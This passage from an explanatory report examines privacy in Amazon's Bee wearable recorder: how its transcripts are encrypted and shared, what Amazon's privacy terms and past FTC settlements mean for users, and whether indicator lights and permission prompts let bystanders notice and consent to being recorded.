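Apple uses a similar approach for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. *Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple prefers to process data on the device, and regards end-to-end encryption as its strongest defence for sensitive data in the cloud. Where a cloud service can't use end-to-end encryption, Apple tries to process the data only briefly or to hide whose it is. As with Bee, the phone checks the server's software against a public log before sending anything the server can read.

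The two systems differ most in what data they keep. Apple designed its servers to use a customer's data only to answer the request and to keep none of it afterwards. Bee is meant to serve as a memory, so its servers hold years of encrypted text and may have a working key to it for a week at a time. An attacker who broke into one of Apple's servers could see the requests passing through it, but one who broke into a Bee server that holds keys might be able to read a customer's whole history, including everything that Sam has said to Nora since she bought the device.

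Apple also committed to publishing the software images for every production version of Private Cloud Compute, so that researchers can examine the programs behind the log entries. Apple designs its own server chips, so its customers have to trust one company for both hardware and software, as Bee's customers may have to. Publishing the software gives outsiders some way to catch Apple in a mistake or a lie.

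Amazon couldn't adopt Apple's practice of not retaining user data, because Bee's product depends on keeping records of conversations. It could publish Bee's server software and attestation method without exposing any customer's conversations, because the encryption keys are what keep the text secret.

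## When can conversation data leave the protected system, and which terms apply?

Amazon promises that nobody else can open Nora's transcripts and summaries "unless customers choose to share their data". Bee gives customers several ways to share, and its encryption no longer protects a copy once it leaves the system.

| Way out | What leaves | Who can then read it | Off by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
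| Alexa+ | Summaries, insights, to-dos, answers to questions | Amazon's Alexa service; anyone who hears the answer | Yes |
| Amazon.com | Products mentioned in conversation | Amazon's shopping systems; anyone who shares the account | Yes |
| Gmail, Google Calendar, Outlook | Emails, drafts, invitations | Google or Microsoft; the recipients | Yes |
| Developer interface | Almost everything in the account | Any program or AI service the user connects | Yes |
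| The user's own sharing | Whatever she forwards, copies or shows | Whoever receives it | No setting; she only has to act |

The Alexa, shopping, email and calendar connections are part of Bee Pro, and Nora chooses which ones to switch on.

### Asking Alexa

Once Nora connects Alexa+, she can ask it for a meeting summary or her to-dos. The text has to leave Bee's protected servers in readable form so that Alexa can say it aloud. If she asks a kitchen speaker which book Sam suggested, her flatmate hears the answer too.

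Amazon also keeps records of what people ask Alexa. Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* explains how customers can review and delete their voice recordings, transcripts and typed requests. Nora's question alone would therefore leave a record that Sam had suggested a book. Amazon's *About Alexa for Shopping* refers more broadly to reviewing "all of your Alexa interactions", which probably includes the answers. If so, asking for a summary of the café conversation would also save that summary in her Alexa history, and deleting the conversation in Bee might not remove it from there.

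The Alexa connection may also affect what Nora sees in the shop. Amazon says that what customers share with Alexa "informs your shopping experience on Amazon". Amazon wrote this about Alexa in general and may treat answers drawn from Bee differently. But if Nora asks Alexa about the book, it could still appear among her recommendations, even with the shopping connection off.

### Sam's book on Nora's homepage

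*Amazon's new AI devices can listen to conversations* (Bishop, 2026) reports that only users who opt in and subscribe to Bee Pro get shopping suggestions. Suppose Nora has done both, and Sam recommends a novel to her in the café. A model on Bee's servers identifies the novel as something Amazon sells, and the next morning it appears on her Amazon homepage.

For that to happen, Amazon's shop has to receive something from Bee. It is unclear whether this is the sentence, the title or only a product number. A product number would be enough, and would reveal the least. Bee could show the same suggestion in its own app without sending the shop anything, by searching a copy of the catalogue inside the protected system. But Amazon's shopping servers build the homepage, so they need data identifying the book to show there.

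Amazon says these suggestions are based on items "you mention", while Bishop writes of products "people mention". Under Amazon's wording, Sam's recommendation might count only if Nora repeats the title, which she could easily do. But Bee can already find a friend's book suggestion for Alexa, so the software evidently processes what friends say.

Nora opted in by subscribing and by connecting her account, but Sam did neither. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon’s new Bee AI devices have a bystander problem*, reports that Jeff Williams, a former AWS security engineer, doesn't think the device's own safeguards solve this problem, because the permission prompt and the light reach the wearer and not the people being recorded. Even if Sam had agreed to Nora taking notes, he might not have expected them to reach a shop.

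A novel reveals very little about Sam, and Amazon's shop doesn't need a record of who recommended it. Other products could reveal more. If the microphone caught one of the strangers at the next table saying they needed a blood glucose meter, a meter might appear on Nora's homepage. Anyone who shares her Amazon account could see it and might draw the wrong conclusion about her health. Amazon could prevent much of this by leaving out health products, or by using only items the user names herself.

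Bell expected something like this before Amazon announced it, predicting "very convenient, very specific Amazon recommendations" in *Amazon is turning Bee's wearable into a proactive 'second brain'*. After the launch, Eric Hal Schwartz's TechRadar opinion piece, *Amazon's new Bee AI device*, called the feature "deeply unsettling". Nora can turn it off.

### Email and calendars

When Nora connects Gmail, Google Calendar or Microsoft Outlook, data moves in both directions. Bee can look for patterns across her emails, calendar and conversations, so it can combine messages Sam wrote to her months ago with the record of what he said aloud.

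Data can also move in the other direction. Suppose Bee drafts the message giving Sam the landlord's number and saves it in Gmail. Google then holds a readable copy before Nora decides whether to send it. A calendar entry may reach more people, because many people share their calendars with a partner or colleagues, and an employer can usually read what is in a work account. Anyone who read an entry called "Dinner with Sam after flat viewing" would learn that he is moving.

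Nora could reveal the same thing by typing the entry herself, but when Bee writes it, Bee may include details she would have left out. She can limit this by reading each draft, although Amazon also advertises that Bee can create an invitation and "handle it for you".

She can also forward a summary to a friend or read it out at dinner, and no technical protection could prevent that. Amazon's statement that audio "cannot be accessed or shared" doesn't apply to the text.

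### The developer interface

Bee's tools for programmers let much more data leave the protected system, and anyone with the iPhone app can use them. Bee's *Developer Mode* tells users to tap the app's version number five times in the settings. They can then log in from a computer and use Bee's command-line tool.

One command in this tool copies all of a user's data to the computer, and Bee calls it the tool's most powerful feature. The copies are ordinary text files, so anyone who can use Nora's computer can read them without the key on her phone. They may also remain in a backup long after she deletes the conversation in the app.

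Bee's *MCP* gives one command for connecting the account to Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, and another for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The assistant can then read transcripts, remembered facts, photos, the places Nora has visited and her current location. It can also change or delete facts. Bee says this happens "with your data staying on your machine", which is misleading. The program that fetches the data runs on Nora's computer, but the models behind Claude and Codex normally run on their makers' servers. Anthropic or OpenAI therefore receives whatever the assistant reads, even though Bee otherwise tries to keep readable text away from outside AI companies.

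Text can also leave the protected system during the conversation. Bee's *Realtime Sync* describes a live feed that gives each utterance a speaker label, such as "speaker_1", so another program could receive Sam's words while he is still in the café.

Bee's *API* explains how to run a local server that passes Bee data to other programs. Bee warns users not to expose it to the internet because it gives "unauthenticated access", meaning that it requires no password. By default, only programs on the same computer can reach it, but a malicious program could be among them. Developers can also connect directly to Bee's servers with a token, a long string that works like a password. A thief who copied the token could probably read the account from anywhere for as long as Bee's servers had a working key.

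Most customers will never tap a version number five times, and those who do probably know more about the risks than the average customer. The people they talk to cannot know that they have done it.

### What Bee promised and what Amazon's notice allows

On its Pioneer page, Bee answered "Absolutely not" to the question of whether it would sell customers' data or use it for AI training. It also promised not to monetize the data or share it with third parties.

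In November 2026, Bee's privacy page showed Amazon's general Privacy Notice, last updated on 30 June. In it, Amazon says it may use customers' personal information to recommend products, show interest-based advertising, and "develop or deploy our generative AI models". Amazon also says it isn't in the business of selling customers' information and doesn't use information that personally identifies someone to show them interest-based ads. But the permissions are much broader than a Pioneer owner would expect from the product page.

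Bee used to have its own notice. AI Engineer lists one dated 2 September 2025 among the resources for Korshakov's talk, so it was apparently still in use after the acquisition. BGR reported that the notice allowed Bee to share data with affiliates and service providers, including AI services. The notice also said that Bee hadn't sold personal information in the previous year but had "shared" limited data with advertisers. This may have been ordinary marketing data, such as who had visited Bee's website, and not anything from conversations. Still, "no sharing with third parties" was already too simple a description when that notice was in force.

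The general notice now appears to have replaced Bee's own. It applies to devices and apps that refer to it, and Bee's privacy page displays it in full. Bell also quotes Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice president in charge of Alexa and Echo, as calling Bee "certainly an Amazon device and service". Amazon (2024) makes the same notice part of the agreement for its own devices, but it is unclear whether that agreement covers Bee.

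Nothing in the general notice withdraws the earlier promises Bee made to Pioneer owners. The notice lists what Amazon may do with personal information across all its businesses, and a company can hold that general permission while promising not to use it for one product. Amazon's *Conditions of Use* also gives a service's own terms priority over the general conditions when the two conflict. An FAQ may not count as such terms, but the rule suggests that the more specific document should take priority.

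Pioneer owners have a stronger argument under Amazon's own notice. Amazon says there that when it buys a business, customer information remains subject to the promises in any earlier privacy notice. It also says it will always get affected customers' consent before making its policies materially less protective of information it has already collected. Conversations from before the change should therefore keep whatever protection Bee's notice gave them. The acquisition clause mentions only privacy notices, so it doesn't clearly cover the FAQ's ban on training, but the second commitment covers "policies and practices" and may be broad enough to include the ban.

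Someone who bought a Frontier in October 2026 is in a weaker position. Amazon told that customer that it deletes the audio and can't read the transcripts, but it is unclear whether Amazon has also promised not to train AI models on data from the new devices. The general notice most likely governs Frontier and Eclipse data, except where Amazon has made a narrower promise about Bee.

This may make little practical difference for text that stays encrypted, since Amazon can't train a model on transcripts it can't read. The terms matter most for data that has left the protected system. If Nora clicks on Sam's book, the click becomes part of her ordinary Amazon browsing history, which the general notice allows Amazon to use for advertising. "No monetizing" is also hard to reconcile with a feature that helps Amazon sell things people talk about, unless connecting the account counts as permission.

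Sam accepted none of these documents. Under Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* (2026), the account holder agrees on behalf of everyone who uses Alexa under the account, but Sam didn't use Alexa when he talked to Nora.

### What police and litigants could get from Amazon

Amazon says in its Privacy Notice that it releases personal information when it believes doing so is appropriate to comply with the law, or to protect the rights, property or safety of Amazon or others. The notice has no separate rule for Bee.

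American police can usually get basic account details from a company with a subpoena, but they generally need a warrant for the contents of private communications. Amazon could tell them who Nora is, how she pays and probably when her device was in use. It could also hand over her stored transcripts, but only in encrypted form, because her phone has the only permanent copy of the key. If Amazon deletes the audio as it promises, it would have none to hand over.

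Amazon may have readable copies of conversation data outside the protected system. If Nora asked Alexa for a summary, or the shop received a list of products from Bee, Amazon could probably produce those records like any others. Police have asked for Alexa data before. In an Arkansas murder case, Amazon resisted a demand for Echo recordings until the defendant agreed to their release in 2017.

Second, Bee's servers have a working key for up to a week at a time, and a court might order Amazon to write software that captures it. American law on such orders is unsettled. In 2016, the FBI got an order requiring Apple to write software to help open a locked iPhone, and Apple refused. The government dropped the case after finding another way in, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. Amazon could make arguments similar to Apple's. To comply, it would have to enter the new software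 in Bee's public log, where somebody might notice it.

A private litigant, such as someone suing Nora, would get even less from Amazon. The federal Stored Communications Act generally bars the companies it covers from giving message contents to a private party, even in response to a subpoena. The Act probably covers Bee, since it applies to services that store and process data for the public, but this is untested.

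### What they could get from Nora

Nora's phone is a much better source for police, because it has the key and can display the text. The Supreme Court ruled in *Riley v. California* in 2014 that police generally need a warrant to search a phone, even after arresting its owner. Courts disagree about when police can force someone to unlock one. If Nora unlocks hers for them, or they get in some other way, they can read the text despite the encryption on Amazon's servers.

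Conversation data can leave the protected system through a civil case, without a security breach. Suppose Nora's old landlord sues her over damage to the flat, and she once talked to Sam about it. The landlord's lawyers can ask her for relevant documents, and a court can order her to produce the transcript. It would include Sam's remarks about the landlord, although Sam isn't part of the case and may not know that the transcript exists.

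Nora also can't safely delete the transcript once she expects a lawsuit. She then has to take reasonable steps to keep relevant evidence, and a court can penalise her for destroying it. If she is on the free tier, where summaries last 14 days, she might have to export them or pay for Pro to preserve them.

Copies outside Bee make conversations easier to obtain. A search of Nora's computer could turn up a folder of exported conversations. Police could also send demands to Google, Microsoft, Anthropic or OpenAI for any conversation data they still hold.

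### How US law punishes a false privacy promise

The United States has no general federal privacy law for consumers, so regulators mostly rely on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

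If Amazon kept Bee audio for a month while advertising that it never stores any, the FTC would have a fairly simple case, since customers plausibly buy the device partly because of that claim. The general Privacy Notice probably wouldn't help Amazon much, because the FTC doesn't normally accept fine print as a cure for a clear and prominent claim. Discovering the storage would be harder, because the FTC needs a reason to investigate before it can demand internal documents, including the audit reports that Bee doesn't publish.

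Section 5 also bans unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. This ban might suit bystanders better, because Sam couldn't have avoided a recording he didn't know about. But the FTC would have to show that he was substantially injured, and a book recommendation on someone else's homepage probably doesn't qualify.

Most companies settle, usually by accepting an order, often for 20 years, that prohibits the conduct and may require outside assessments or the deletion of data. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5 alone. It can seek large penalties when a company breaks an existing order or when another law allows them. In 2021, the Supreme Court also ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency couldn't recover customers' money through the court procedure it had mostly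 used. State attorneys general can also sue under their states' consumer-protection laws. Customers who sue Amazon face the limits on damages and the dispute rules that its Privacy Notice incorporates.

### The Alexa and Ring settlements

The FTC brought two privacy cases against Amazon's businesses in 2023, and both are relevant to Bee. Amazon settled both cases but denied breaking the law.

Amazon agreed to pay $25 million in the Alexa case, which the Justice Department filed for the FTC. BGR describes the conduct as keeping children's recordings indefinitely. The complaint also alleged that when parents asked Amazon to delete their children's data, it deleted the recordings but kept some written transcripts. Amazon had to pay a penalty because the case also involved a children's online privacy law that allows penalties for a first violation. Bee isn't repeating the alleged deception, since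 it openly keeps text after deleting audio, but the case shows why a promise about recordings shouldn't reassure anyone about transcripts.

Ring, which Amazon bought in 2018, agreed to pay $5.8 million for customer refunds. The FTC alleged that Ring let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos, and that one employee viewed thousands of recordings of women in their homes. It also accused Ring of using videos to train algorithms without proper consent and of failing to keep hackers out of accounts. Some of the alleged conduct took place before Amazon owned the company. Bee's encryption would directly address the problem of employee access if it works as Korshakov describes.

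Together the two payments came to about half an hour of Amazon's sales that year. The orders may have mattered more. Ring had to delete the data and algorithms it had made from videos it shouldn't have reviewed, and Amazon had to stop misrepresenting how it handles Alexa users' voice data. The second order centres on Alexa, and it is unclear whether it also covers Bee. If it does, a false claim about deleting audio could bring penalties straight away.

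In 2024, the FTC sent about $5.6 million to roughly 117,000 Ring customers. Amazon has since given Alexa users less control in some respects. BGR reports that Amazon removed an Echo setting in 2025 that kept voice recordings from going to the cloud, and that it moved all Prime members to Alexa+ in 2026 without a way to opt out. In 2025, Amazon also agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. The Prime case, which wasn't about privacy, rested partly on a law that allows penalties for a first violation, and the payment was 100 times as large as the one over Alexa.

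## What are people nearby told, and do they notice?

Amazon makes its promises about Bee to Nora. Sam and the strangers at the next table have no account or app, so they can only learn about the recorder from the device or from her. The relevant features are the indicator light, the microphone button, the automatic shut-off and the permission prompt. Only the light could inform a bystander without Nora's help, and the limited evidence suggests that many people would miss it or not know what it meant.

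| Safeguard | What it does | For Sam, across the table | For the strangers | For someone on a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator light | Shines while the device processes audio | He may see it, unless a sleeve covers it | They probably won't see it | They can't see it |
| Microphone button | Lets Nora start and stop capture | He can ask her to press it | They could ask, if they knew | They could ask, if they knew |
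| Automatic shut-off | Stops capture after a period without sound | No help while he talks | No help while anyone nearby talks | No help during the call |
| Permission prompt | Reminds Nora to ask | A question, if she asks it | Probably nothing | A question, if she asks it |

### A prompt about "call participants"

At launch, Amazon said its software prompts users to get permission from "call participants" each time they start a recording. Amazon said this when describing the Eclipse, with a phone call as the example, but applied it to "all Bee devices", so Frontier owners should get the prompt too.

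Amazon probably meant "call participants" to include Sam, who is sitting in front of Nora, although the literal wording leaves Sam out. The company advertises the Frontier for restaurants and offices, where most conversations aren't calls, and Bishop reports that it has also spoken more generally of reminders to ask permission. But "participants" is hard to apply to the strangers, who take no part in Nora's conversation, so she could follow the prompt exactly without ever speaking to them.

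The prompt also comes when a recording starts, not when a new person arrives. If Nora presses the button at breakfast and leaves the device on, she gets the prompt hours before she meets Sam. Someone who wears the Frontier all day, as Amazon hopes, could record a dozen people after a single prompt.

The Frontier has no display, so the prompt presumably appears on Nora's phone, which may be in her bag when she presses the button on her wrist. It is unclear whether the software waits for her to respond before it starts recording. A user who records six meetings every working day would see the prompt about 1,500 times a year, and would probably soon stop reading it.

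Even so, I expect the prompt to help Sam more than the light does, if Nora acts on it. She can explain in one sentence that the band turns speech into text and that she keeps the text, which a light can't convey. But Amazon hasn't published any data on how often users ask.

### Why the shut-off fails in a café

Amazon doesn't explain what counts as "sound" for the silence timer. Background music or a coffee machine would keep the device on if any noise counts, and the strangers' conversation would keep it on even if only speech does. Bee could count only Nora's voice, which it can already recognise, but Amazon hasn't said that it does. BGR raised the same doubt about the Pioneer, which stops after 15 minutes of silence but may keep going if it picks up other people's voices.

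Suppose Sam leaves the café at one o'clock and Nora reads there until three. Nobody within range of the microphone is talking to her, but the strangers keep talking, with pauses of only a minute or two, so a 15-minute timer never runs out. At 150 words a minute, two hours of steady conversation would come to 18,000 words. The noise filter may discard most of them, but the shut-off wouldn't stop the device from picking them up.

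A silence timer stops the device only when there is nothing to hear, so it can't protect anyone in the middle of a conversation. It helps people who arrive later. If Nora goes home, reads quietly for fifteen minutes and falls asleep, the shut-off prevents the device from capturing her flatmate's phone call that evening. To start recording again, she has to press the button, which should bring up another permission prompt. As long as the room is sometimes silent, a shorter timer is better for bystanders because it stops the recording sooner and should make these prompts more frequent.

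### Williams's criticism and Amazon's reply

Jeff Williams, a former AWS engineer who is now chief information security officer at Sigma360, made the most direct criticism of these safeguards, which is that the prompt and the light reach only the wearer. When Bishop reported this criticism on 16 October 2026, the day after the launch, Amazon pointed to its safeguards, including the automatic shut-off and the reminders to ask permission.

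Williams is clearly right about the prompt. His point about the light is a little too strong for Sam, who could see a lit wristband across a small table, but it seems about right for the strangers.

Amazon's reply doesn't really answer him, because both safeguards it named depend on the user. The reply makes sense only if informing other people is the user's job. There is a reasonable case for this, since Nora chose to record, Amazon can't contact the strangers, and people who use tape recorders and phones have always had this responsibility. But someone who puts a tape recorder on a table has to think about it, and everyone else can see it. Amazon is selling a soft wristband that people can wear for a week, and the less Nora notices it, the less likely she is to mention it.

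Critics of Meta's smart glasses have made much the same complaint. Fortune (2026) quotes one expert as saying that manufacturers are "making it safe for the consumer" but not for the people nearby. The University of Oxford (2026) published an expert comment on the glasses with a similar objection, that the only hope for people being recorded is to notice a small flashing light.

Limitless, one of Bee's competitors, has publicly accepted part of this criticism. Its Pendant recorder has a white light, which the company's help page once said was there "so everyone you meet with understands that it is recording" (Liou, *How should I tell people that the Pendant is recording?*). A later version, Liou's *How to Ask for Consent and Let Others Know You Are Recording*, says it is "not enough to simply rely on this light" and requires users to speak to everyone they want to record. It also says the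 light should always face outwards and that hiding it breaks the company's terms.

### How the light changed

Bee's founders, Zollo and Ethan Sutin, first answered concerns about bystanders by describing how the software handles voices. In Android Authority's *I tried a new AI wearable at CES 2025* (2025), the reviewer asked them whether people would be upset about being secretly recorded. They replied that Bee learns its owner's voice and focuses only on what the owner says. An optional setting could make it ignore all other voices, but its record of every conversation would then include only the owner's side.

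Sutin told Larry's World, for *Wearing a device that listens to everything you say and hear*, that Bee concentrates mostly on the wearer's voice but also takes in the surrounding context. Amazon now advertises Bee's ability to remember a book that a friend suggested, so the founders' original answer, that Bee keeps only the owner's words, no longer describes the product. Whether bystanders see a light therefore matters much more than it would if Bee kept only those words.

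In July 2025, ConsumerAffairs reported in *Amazon acquires a wearable company whose product is always listening* that the Pioneer's light was red when the owner muted the device and off when it was recording. The report is secondhand, but it fits how the device worked then. According to nextpit, it recorded everything around the owner unless she muted it. The red light would have been useful to her because it showed that Bee was missing the conversation. But to Sam, an unlit band looked switched off when it was recording.

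Bee later reversed this. On its help page, Bee says the Pioneer's light is green when the device is recording and off when it isn't, and Amazon described the same in January 2026. It isn't clear when Bee made the change or whether it did so through a software update. If an update was enough, Pioneers that never received it may still signal the old way, and Amazon could change the light again on devices people already own.

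The new arrangement is much better for bystanders, but they still have to notice the light. BGR thought the green light wasn't immediately visible, especially on a wrist. For the Frontier and the Eclipse, Amazon promises a "visible indicator light" but doesn't give its colour.

### Do people notice recording lights?

There is surprisingly little direct evidence on wearables. Bukhari, Sajid and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality*, studied people who are near someone wearing a headset or smart glasses but are busy, facing away or unable to see well. They began by asking eight researchers who knew the technology to design better signals. The researchers worked in pairs for 30 minutes and came up with seven ideas, which Bukhari and colleagues merged into five:

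- a large screen on the front of the headset with a bright message such as "Recording in Progress"
- a similar screen showing the live video and the faces captured in the past minute
- an alert sent to every nearby phone when recording starts
- an alert sent to a bystander's phone when the wearer looks at that person while recording
- a light and a repeating tone that become more insistent if the headset detects a bystander

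Seven other participants, all students with some headset experience, then read descriptions of these designs. They imagined being bystanders in eight situations and rated how useful each signal would be on a five-point scale. In four of these situations, the bystander was absorbed in something, such as taking an exam, playing volleyball or filling in a form at a bank, and participants gave purely visual signals low ratings. When the situation was also private, they preferred signals that combined sight with sound or a phone alert.

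The study was too small to settle much. The team had calculated that it needed 28 participants for adequate statistical power, but it recruited only seven. More importantly, the study didn't test whether people would notice the signals. Participants never saw a working device, and they already knew what each signal meant, which a stranger in a café would have to work out.

The two visual designs were screens across the front of a headset, one with a written message, and both would be much easier to notice than a light on a wristband. If busy people expect to miss a screen like that, they would probably miss Nora's light too.

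Bukhari and colleagues also cite earlier research with similar findings. Koelle and colleagues found that status lights were often too subtle to show that a camera was recording, and that people strongly preferred a physical shutter over the lens. O'Hagan and colleagues found that what bystanders want depends on the kind of data and their relationship to the wearer, and that a simple light may be enough for routine activities, which gives Amazon some support. Sam might be content with a light while he recommends a novel, but the strangers would probably want more than that before someone's device captured their talk about test results.

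In *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff and colleagues tested whether people noticed the light beside a laptop's webcam when it came on. Only 45% noticed while working on the computer, and 5% while doing a task on paper in front of it. A laptop isn't a wearable, but these people were facing the light at close range, and strangers near someone wearing a Bee would not be.

The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that none of the women who told the BBC about being filmed with smart glasses had noticed the light. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who noticed the light might have objected or walked away and so never appeared in a video. The BBC also found online videos showing how to cover or disable the light, so it may not have been visible to some of the women.

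### What a green light means to a stranger

The light doesn't inform bystanders who don't know what it means. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), told the Daily Beast that people constantly see lights and hear pings from other people's devices, and that it would never occur to her that one of them was meant to disclose a recording (interview excerpted in EPIC, 2023). She suggested, half-jokingly, that people who record should wear a shirt announcing it.

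Makers of recorders don't agree on a colour either. Bee's Pioneer shows green while recording and the Limitless Pendant shows white. The Vibe Dot shows solid red while recording and solid green when its battery is full. Fieldy's recorder also shows steady green when fully charged. Someone familiar with either of those last two devices could see a green light on Nora's wrist and think her band was fully charged. Many fitness trackers also shine green light into the skin to measure heart rate, so people could mistake a recording light on a wristband for a heart rate sensor.

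Bystanders would have good reason to learn a recording signal if different devices used the same one. Speakers at an industry conference in June 2025 called for a shared approach for this reason (AWE, *Evolving Bystander Signaling Norms and Industry Standards in the Era of AI*, 2025). Takhshid (2024) goes further in *Wearable AI, Bystander Notice, and the Question of Privacy Frictions*, proposing that the law require "privacy frictions", deliberate design inconveniences that serve as notice and consent.

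A shared signal would also have to be hard to switch off. Fieldy users can turn off the recording light in the app while the device continues to record. Meta's glasses, by contrast, already disable the camera when something covers the light, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that an update will also disable it if the glasses detect that someone has tampered with the light or destroyed it. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, a bill would prohibit making and selling devices designed to defeat the warning light or sound on a wearable recorder.

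Meta's rule would be awkward for the Frontier because a sleeve can cover a wristband. A device that stopped recording whenever this happened would be nearly useless in winter. If it keeps recording, Nora can hide the light without meaning to, and the microphones may still pick up speech through the cloth.

### From a camera to a microphone

Most of this evidence concerns cameras, and Sam may be more likely to notice the light than some of it suggests. Someone who films strangers on a beach may pass each of them in a minute, but Sam sits opposite Nora for an hour with the light on throughout, so he has many more chances to see it. He also knows her well enough to ask what it is.

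The camera findings are probably too optimistic for the strangers. A camera's light is usually next to the lens, so people in the picture are facing roughly the right way to see it, but sound reaches a microphone from every side. The Frontier could pick up someone sitting behind Nora, or people talking at the next table while her hand is in her lap.

Apart from the light, people also get fewer clues from a microphone than from a camera. Gene Kang, a partner at the law firm Rivkin Radler, told Fortune that people know what is happening when someone holds a phone up to their face, which may matter to whether they have legally consented. Nora doesn't have to point the Frontier at anyone or hold it up. The shutter that people preferred in Koelle's study has no obvious equivalent for a microphone, since sound can pass through a cover that would block a lens. To be sure the device has stopped listening,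 Sam has to trust the light or ask Nora to leave the band in another room.

A sound could reach people who aren't looking. Bee already makes a Pioneer user's phone beep when she holds down the button to ask a question, to show that voice mode is active. It could also make the phone beep when capture starts, though people nearby would have no more reason to understand a beep than a light. A short spoken announcement would be clearer, but many users would find it embarrassing in a café.

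An announcement would make more sense on a call. When an iPhone records a call with Apple's own feature, everyone on the line hears a message. A similar message is more important for the Eclipse than for the Frontier, because the Eclipse sits on the back of a phone. If Nora lays the phone on a table with the screen facing up, the Eclipse's light may be face down. When she uses it to plan a vacation with her family, as Amazon suggests, relatives on the other end of the call can't see the light wherever she puts the phone.

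## Could a recorder obtain real consent from bystanders?

Sam could really consent to being recorded if Nora explains what the device does and makes it easy for him to say no. The strangers at the next table are much harder to ask, so the only practical way to respect their wishes may be not to record what they say.

To consent, people have to know what the device captures and what the user keeps, have a real chance to refuse, and be able to withdraw if they change their minds. Bee's light and permission prompt at most help inform people, so Nora has to do the rest.

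### What Sam would need to know

If Nora asked only "Do you mind if I record this?", Sam would probably picture an audio file that nobody would ever play. Bee instead deletes the audio and keeps text that Nora can search and that software can combine with her other conversations. To give real consent, Sam would need to know this, how long Nora keeps the text, and whether she has connected Bee to her email or Amazon's store.

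Nora could explain this in a few sentences. The Ethics Centre's *Should your AI notetaker be in the room?* includes a meeting script in which the speaker names the companies whose technology the notetaker uses, says they won't train AI on the data, and offers to take notes by hand instead. Nora could say something similar about Bee, although she might struggle to answer a question about AI training.

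Her explanation could also go out of date. Suppose she tells Sam that she is on the free tier and will have only a summary, which she can keep for 14 days. If she subscribes the following week, she gets transcripts and unlimited storage. The permission prompt should remind her to ask him again the next time she records, but he may assume the old terms still apply unless she tells him they have changed.

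Sam also can't know at the start what he will end up saying. He might agree while they are discussing novels and be talking about his marriage an hour later. A considerate user would switch the device off at that point, or at least ask again.

Afterwards, Sam can't check what Bee recorded about him unless Nora shows him. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) raises the same problem with a research assistant that listens to conversations, where the people nearby "cannot see or query the profile it keeps".

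### The cost of asking and of refusing

Asking for consent can be awkward, and the person asking may fear that it will change the conversation. In *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026), interviewers felt ethically obliged to disclose an AI tool but worried that this would damage rapport and trust. Nora might have the same worry about interrupting a friend who has just started to confide in her.

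People seem fairly willing to be recorded for a limited purpose. *AutoMeet* (2025), a study of automated minutes in automotive engineering, asked staff whether they would accept recording if the audio was deleted after processing and used for nothing else. The 41 answers averaged 1.59 on a scale from 1 (yes) to 4 (no). Twelve people cited the need to protect personal or confidential information, the most common reason against recording. Bee also offers to delete audio after processing, but its text can be used for many purposes besides minutes.

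Support looks weaker for devices that listen all the time. *Overhearing LLM Agents* (2025) cites a 2019 survey by Tabassum and colleagues in which fewer than half of respondents would feel comfortable with recording by an "always-listening" device. Deleting the audio doesn't reassure everyone. *WSCoach* (2025) reports that three of the 12 people who tried a speech coach that discarded sound immediately still worried that it might process something sensitive.

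Users and bystanders also disagree about whether the user should have to ask. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 232 current or potential wearers of camera glasses and 293 potential bystanders in China. Bystanders wanted prior consent significantly more than wearers were willing to offer it. In sensitive settings, 65–90% of bystanders said they would take some defensive action. Respondents were describing imagined encounters with cameras, and people may be more polite face to face with a friend.

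That politeness is a problem for consent. Sam may say yes because a no would sound like an accusation, and refusing would be even harder if Nora were his manager. In a meeting, a user who took refusals seriously would have to switch the recorder off if even one person objected. If each of six colleagues independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all six agreed would be only 53%.

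How Nora asks matters too. Limitless, the maker of the Pendant recorder, suggests that its users say "I use this because I have a terrible memory", which is more likely to get a yes than boasting about the tool. Liou, who writes the company's help pages, also tells users to mention the AI and offer to pause, which makes a yes better informed. Liou's *The importance of consent* recommends putting the request in the calendar invitation as well, so that people have time to think and can refuse in private.

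If Sam does say no, Nora only has to press the button on her Bee to comply, so the difficulty is almost entirely social.

### Why Amazon can't delete Sam's words

Suppose Sam agrees to be recorded, regrets it the next day, and asks Amazon to delete everything he said. Zollo said in Engadget's *Bee has been busy since its acquisition by Amazon last year* (2026) that neither Bee nor Amazon ever has access to transcripts. If so, the encryption that keeps Amazon's staff from reading Sam's conversation also prevents them from searching for his words, or even confirming that Amazon holds any.

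Amazon could perhaps build a search that ran inside the protected servers while they had Nora's key. But the software would have to distinguish Sam from other people with the same name, probably by his voice or by details he supplied. Amazon also has good reason not to build such a tool, because it would let an outsider trigger a search of customers' private conversations, and police would soon ask to use it.

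Withdrawing consent is easier when the company can access the recordings. Beam, which provides a note-taking tool for support sessions, says its staff can manually delete a recording whenever someone asks. However, its clients have to trust the company with the recording.

With Bee, Sam has to ask Nora to delete what he said. She can delete the whole conversation, but it is unclear whether she can remove only his lines, or whether deleting the conversation also deletes the facts Bee extracted from it. Any copies she has exported or emailed would remain. She may also refuse, because the conversation was hers too.

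Sam also shouldn't expect her to remove sensitive passages without being asked. In *Before You Say It* (2026), 14 people wore a recording smartwatch for 7–10 days and then reviewed their transcripts. On average they removed 0.16% of the text, or about one word in 600. The researchers had told them to get consent before each interaction, so they may have had little to remove, but the people they had talked to didn't review the transcripts.

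Bee could improve this without weakening the encryption. Nora's phone could send Sam a link that opens only their conversation and lets him mark passages for deletion. She would still have to cooperate, but he could see what he was asking her to delete.

### Why the strangers can't consent

The strangers meet none of the conditions for real consent. They don't know about the recorder, so they can't refuse, and they don't know whose account to ask about if they later want their words deleted.

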